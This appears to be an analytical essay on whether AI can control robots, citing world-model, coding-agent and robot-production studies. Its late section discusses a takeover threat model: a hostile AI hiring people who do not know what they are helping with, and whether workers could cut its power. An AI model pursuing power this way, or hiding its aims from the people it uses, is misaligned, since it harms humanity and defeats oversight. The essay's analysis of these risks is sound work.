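
RT-2 gained no new motions from web images and text. DreamZero and HOST seem to go further, but how much further depends on what counts as new. Ye and colleagues count folding socks as an unseen task if the robot has folded only shirts, because the motions differ, though the two tasks are closely related. Their DROID test is stricter because it uses verbs missing from the data, and DreamZero usually failed on it.

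A world action model has one part that predicts video and another that predicts robot commands. The video part may have been trained on footage of thousands of people untying their shoes. The action part only has to predict which commands move the gripper from one predicted image to the next, and it can learn that from any recording in which the gripper made a similar small movement. This suggests that the model could do an unfamiliar task by combining movements it has already learned. It would also explain why DreamZero made 50% progress on easy tasks after training on 500 hours of varied robot data, but 33% after 500 hours of repetitive data.

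Force is harder to infer this way. A hand tightening a lid may look the same whether it is turning gently or as hard as it can, so even a perfect prediction of the images would not determine the right force. Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero remains weak at tasks that need sub-centimeter precision, such as inserting a key. In the human-video results, too, arm movements improved but finger movements did not improve consistently.

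It is also unclear how much a robot gains from watching people do the particular task. Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero 12 minutes of human video covering nine of its unseen tasks, with no record of the hand movements. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, but the standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The gap is much larger for HOST, which completed 62% of tasks, while the best policy given only a written instruction completed 17%. HOST is therefore the best evidence so far that video can teach a robot a way of moving that its own recordings lack, provided the robot has already learned from a great many recordings of other tasks.

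## Would a cognitively superhuman AI also be physically capable?

A cognitively superhuman AI, meaning one that reasons, plans and writes software better than any person, might need less robot data than today's models or find a way around it. Being physically capable could mean any of three things:

1. controlling whatever robot is available well, straight away
2. acquiring a missing skill quickly, through practice, simulation or code
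3. getting physical work done by any means, including through people

Suppose a water pump fails in a basement where an AI is connected to a two-armed robot. The robot might need a week of training before it could loosen the corroded bolts, but the AI could have the pump running this afternoon by calling a plumber.

### Does control improve along with reasoning?

The best evidence that cognitive ability carries over to robot control is that the success rate on RoboDojo rose from under 1% with GPT-5.5 to over 22% with GPT-6 Astra, using the same tools and instructions. If one new model can make that much difference, a few more might produce an AI that can use almost any robot well.

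Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded no more often than GPT-6 Astra on ManipScope. The argument also assumes that the remaining failures come from poor reasoning and not from missing sensors or a limited interface, which the robot tests haven't settled.

The three robotics PhD students Williams interviewed about Astra disagree about where this leads. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks "it's totally possible to have one large model" that reasons well and produces good movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doesn't expect Astra to "just take over everything", because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, which would probably need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed. Haoxiang You of Yale called Astra "not very useful" at present but said that its abilities had "kind of shocked people".

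Shen's objections apply when Astra chooses each movement while the robot is working. They matter much less if Astra does its work beforehand. Williams expects roboticists to use it this way, to create simulated environments and training data.

### Project Fetch

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic tested how well its Claude models can write software for an unfamiliar robot, a commercially available robot dog. The company randomly split eight of its researchers, none experienced with robots, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to make the robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program the team wrote, and finally with nobody steering.

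The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and reading its sensors. The other team rejected the easiest way to connect because of incorrect information online, and the organizers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

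Before the experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks without people, and it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. In a second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave five of the tasks to a newer model, Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. The table gives total times, with those for Opus 4.7 averaged over three trials.

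| Tasks | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five | Not finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |

Two teams are too few to measure precisely how much Claude helped. But a model working alone was almost 19 times as fast as the faster team. Ilie and colleagues write that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills, and that the gain came from more general progress.

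Opus 4.7 still couldn't make the robot fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball but pushed it with too little control. People steering by hand succeeded after some practice, because they noticed when the ball went off course and corrected their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

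These results support the premise that an AI can quickly work out how to operate an unfamiliar machine through its software. The tasks didn't test whether it can produce the underlying movements, since none required low-level control of the robot's motors.

### Writing a program to play the piano

Zhang and colleagues tested low-level control more directly by having Astra write a program that plays the piano with two simulated robot hands. The program sends the hands 45 joint targets every 0.05 seconds. Astra finishes writing the program before the music starts, so its own delays don't matter.

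Astra could read the musical score, the positions of the 88 keys and the hands' joint angles. After each practice attempt, it learned which keys had sounded and when, then revised its code. It had no human fingerings to copy and no readings of contact forces, and the rules barred it from training a neural network. The researchers graded each performance by F1, which combines the share of played notes that were correct with the share of the piece's notes that Astra played correctly. A perfect performance scores 1.

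| Music | Notes | F1 | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Twinkle, Twinkle", one hand | 14 | 0.907 | 22 | 31 min |
| "Twinkle, Twinkle", two hands | 34 | 0.902 | 33 | 34 min |
| Part of a Chopin nocturne | 117 | 0.599 | 150 | 40 min |

After about half an hour, Astra matched a controller trained by reinforcement learning on an easy piece, the two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle", where the controller scored 0.886. But when Astra had to choose each movement itself to turn a block in a simulated hand, it barely moved the fingers. Its failures under direct control are therefore a poor guide to what it can achieve by writing code.

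However, the piano keys stay in place, so the program has little to react to, and handling a slipping bottle cap would be a much harder test. Astra also wrote fixed sequences of joint positions, which scored 0.901 and 0.920 on the two versions of "Twinkle, Twinkle" without any feedback during the performance.

The researchers also ran the two-handed program, unchanged, on other music. It scored 0.903 on a C major scale but only 0.556 on a D major scale, and 0.683 on "Twinkle, Twinkle" played two semitones higher. The last two pieces need black keys, which may explain their lower scores, although each score comes from a single run. Astra had written a program that played one tune and some similar music well, but not one that could play the piano in general.

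### Can code replace a trained policy?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, propose that agents write programs that control robots with no AI model making decisions in the control loop. The program would use camera images and joint readings to keep a record of the robot, its surroundings and its progress, and would decide every movement from that record. They acknowledge that this requires an accurate record of the scene and sufficiently robust code. Both are easier to achieve for playing a piano than for removing corroded bolts in a basement.

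Programs can have an advantage when a scene changes because they can measure where an object is instead of relying on a memorized position. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes ASPIRE, a system in which a coding agent writes a robot program, examines images from before and after each step, and repairs the code. On LIBERO-PRO, where several VLAs kept reaching for an object's old position, ASPIRE's average success rate rose from 14% to 62% when the agent could examine and rerun its attempts and reuse working skills. Searching over many versions of the program added another 10 percentage points.

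### Training policies on real robots

Coding agents can also train a policy when hand-written code isn't enough. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of up to eight robot stations, each with two arms. The agents first used people's feedback to build software that reset the scene after each attempt and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Then, on their own, they read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robots, and studied the results.

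The agents developed policies that reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. For pin insertion, they had to succeed 50 times in a row. One of the agents ran on GPT-5.5, which had almost never succeeded when it controlled RoboDojo's robot directly.

The 99% figure is less demanding than it looks because the robot could retry up to eight times within an attempt. If the tries were independent, a policy with a 45% chance of success on each would succeed within eight tries about 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues count recovery from failure as part of the skill, which is reasonable for pins but not for tasks where one mistake breaks something.

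These results are the best evidence so far that an AI could acquire a missing skill in hours, with people helping only at the start. They don't settle whether a superhuman AI could learn any skill this way, because the tasks had clear goals that a camera could check and the robot could reset the scene itself. Removing a corroded bolt is harder to practice because each bolt comes loose only once.

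### Practice takes time

A robot takes the same time to insert a pin however capable the engineer testing it is, so a superhuman AI would still have to wait for physical trials. Suppose it has changed a policy and needs to know whether the success rate has risen from 90% to 95%. It would need about 430 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At one minute per attempt, including the reset, both sets would take more than 14 hours on one robot or almost two hours on eight.

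Xiao and colleagues found that using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed from about five hours to two on a task in which the robot pushed a T-shaped block into place, and from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes on pin insertion. These speedups were well short of eightfold. With more robots, the agents spent more time reading about one another's work, and their robots stood idle more often. Better coordination might recover some of the lost speed, and a superhuman AI could also choose its experiments more carefully.

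Simulation avoids the wait for physical trials, but its results may not carry over to a real robot. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues compared learned to push a T-shaped block in simulation by writing rules by hand. Two of them failed with a real robot, where friction and the block's movements were less predictable and varied between attempts and between robots.

An AI also needs to know whether each attempt worked. If that judgment is wrong, working faster only produces more changes that don't help. Li and colleagues argue that trustworthy evidence about what programs do remains hard to get, even as programs become easier to write. On FailBench, a test of judging robot attempts, the best of 13 systems based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

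In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), coding agents worked on a simulated robot's software for several weeks, making 123 rounds of changes. The robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. It never succeeded, although the agents kept making changes that passed their tests.

Part of the explanation is that the task had about 15 steps. Its success rate is the product

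S = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅,

where each p is the probability that a step succeeds once the robot has completed the earlier ones. If every step succeeded 90% of the time, the whole task would succeed only 21% of the time. If an early step always fails, the agents also learn nothing about the later ones. In the last 20 rounds, three of the four fridge scenes failed every time because the robot couldn't find the top shelf.

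The agents' tools could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one. The agents tried to compensate with geometric rules, and the shelf-finding code grew to about 3,000 lines. They later installed vision-language models that might have solved the problem, but the robot never used them. People had to repair the tests, the records or the description of the robot about twice for every change the system accepted.

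Wang concludes that the agent was rarely the bottleneck. The fridge task never succeeded, even after the project switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra partway through. But the agents weren't allowed to alter the tests, and a more capable AI with more freedom might have found the faults that people had to fix. This was also a single long experiment with no comparison group.

The experiment also shows why general knowledge of robots is not enough to control a particular one. The wheeled base behaved very differently from its documentation, and the description given to the agents left out the lift in the robot's torso. A superhuman AI would still have to discover such things by testing the machine. It would also face the same limits on the motors' strength, although it might think of using a longer wrench on the bolt.

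### Letting people do the physical work

An AI that can't control a robot may still be able to hire people to do physical work. Before its robot dog project, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, with people handling the physical tasks. An AI with a bank account and a telephone could rent a building, order equipment and pay technicians to install it.

This possibility matters for arguments about whether AI could take control from people. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that "something with human-like skills, seeking to disempower humanity" would threaten civilization if its population were similar to humanity's or larger. In his argument, individual AIs would not need to be smarter than people, and people could act for them if they had no robots.

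Evidence about robots has little bearing on this argument. If Astra could insert a plug perfectly, a hostile AI would depend less on people, but the argument already allows for that dependence. Robot tests also provide no evidence for or against the argument's other premises, such as that AIs would seek power, that they would cooperate with one another, and that enough people would help them.

One objection is that people would have leverage over an AI that depends on them. People supply the electricity, cooling and replacement parts that data centers need. Workers who realized what they were helping with could refuse, call the police or cut the power. An AI that harmed most of these people would also destroy what it needs to keep running.

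But workers can use their leverage only if they know what is happening and can act together. A technician installing a server may not know who ordered it or why. Many rulers have stayed in power for decades even though rulers have always depended on soldiers and farmers. An AI could also do serious damage through computer networks without much physical work.

The objection is stronger against the idea that an AI could do without people altogether. Without people, robots would have to repair power lines, run mines and make more robots. The evidence about manipulation matters a great deal here because these jobs involve many contact-rich tasks that are still difficult for robots. Even an AI with every necessary skill would need enough robots to do the work.

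### How long would an AI need people?

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. That is about one for every 1,600 people, and most are arms fixed in place. Factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots that year. IFR also counts almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

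*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly production was growing.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
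| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The two largest categories, wheeled robots and drones, would help little with most manual work, since most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners and ordinary drones have no hands. Humanoid production is growing fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Denain and Rivière also consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

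The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. If all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for 500,000 robots a year. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

The estimate assumes that capable robot software already exists, so it doesn't depend on the manipulation results. Those results are evidence about when the surge in demand would begin. The estimate also assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and it leaves out the effect of robots building more robots, both of which a superhuman AI could change.

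Cheap robots could attract a lot of investment. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. This depends on the robot working as well as the person. At a quarter of the person's speed, the robot would take almost six months to pay for itself, and if it needed a full-time supervisor on the same wage, it never would.

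Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, discuss three phases of the expansion in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They expect it to begin with AI directing human workers. Autonomous machines that can reproduce themselves would come next, followed by manufacturing with atomic precision. In Project Fetch, a small example of how the first phase might work, people who knew little about robots got more done with Claude's help.

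Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for a physical economy that eventually doubles every week. How soon this could happen depends on how quickly growth accelerates. Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the number of robots doubled in a year at first, the growth rate would have to double about six times for the number to double every week.

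| Doublings per step (n) | Time until weekly doubling | Increase in robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 years | 64 times |
| 5 | About 10 years | 1 billion times |

If growth started from today's 5 million industrial robots, the second row would require more than 600,000 robots for every person alive. Energy and materials would run out long before that. Weekly doubling is therefore plausible only near the fast end of the range, or with a very different kind of manufacturing.

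One reader's comment on *The industrial explosion* suggests that a superintelligent AI would learn more from each doubling of production than people do, so growth could accelerate sooner than estimated. Another argues that energy limits how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. If its panels took six months to collect the energy needed to build a second factory and that factory's panels, it couldn't copy itself in a week, however intelligent the AI running it was.

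Robot experiments offer evidence about whether robots could assemble a self-copying factory without people, but not about how much energy the factory would need. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, coding agents used what they had learned from inserting pins to train robots to seat graphics processors in a motherboard, with a high success rate. Seating a processor is one of many steps in building a computer, and people set up the experiment and supplied the robots.
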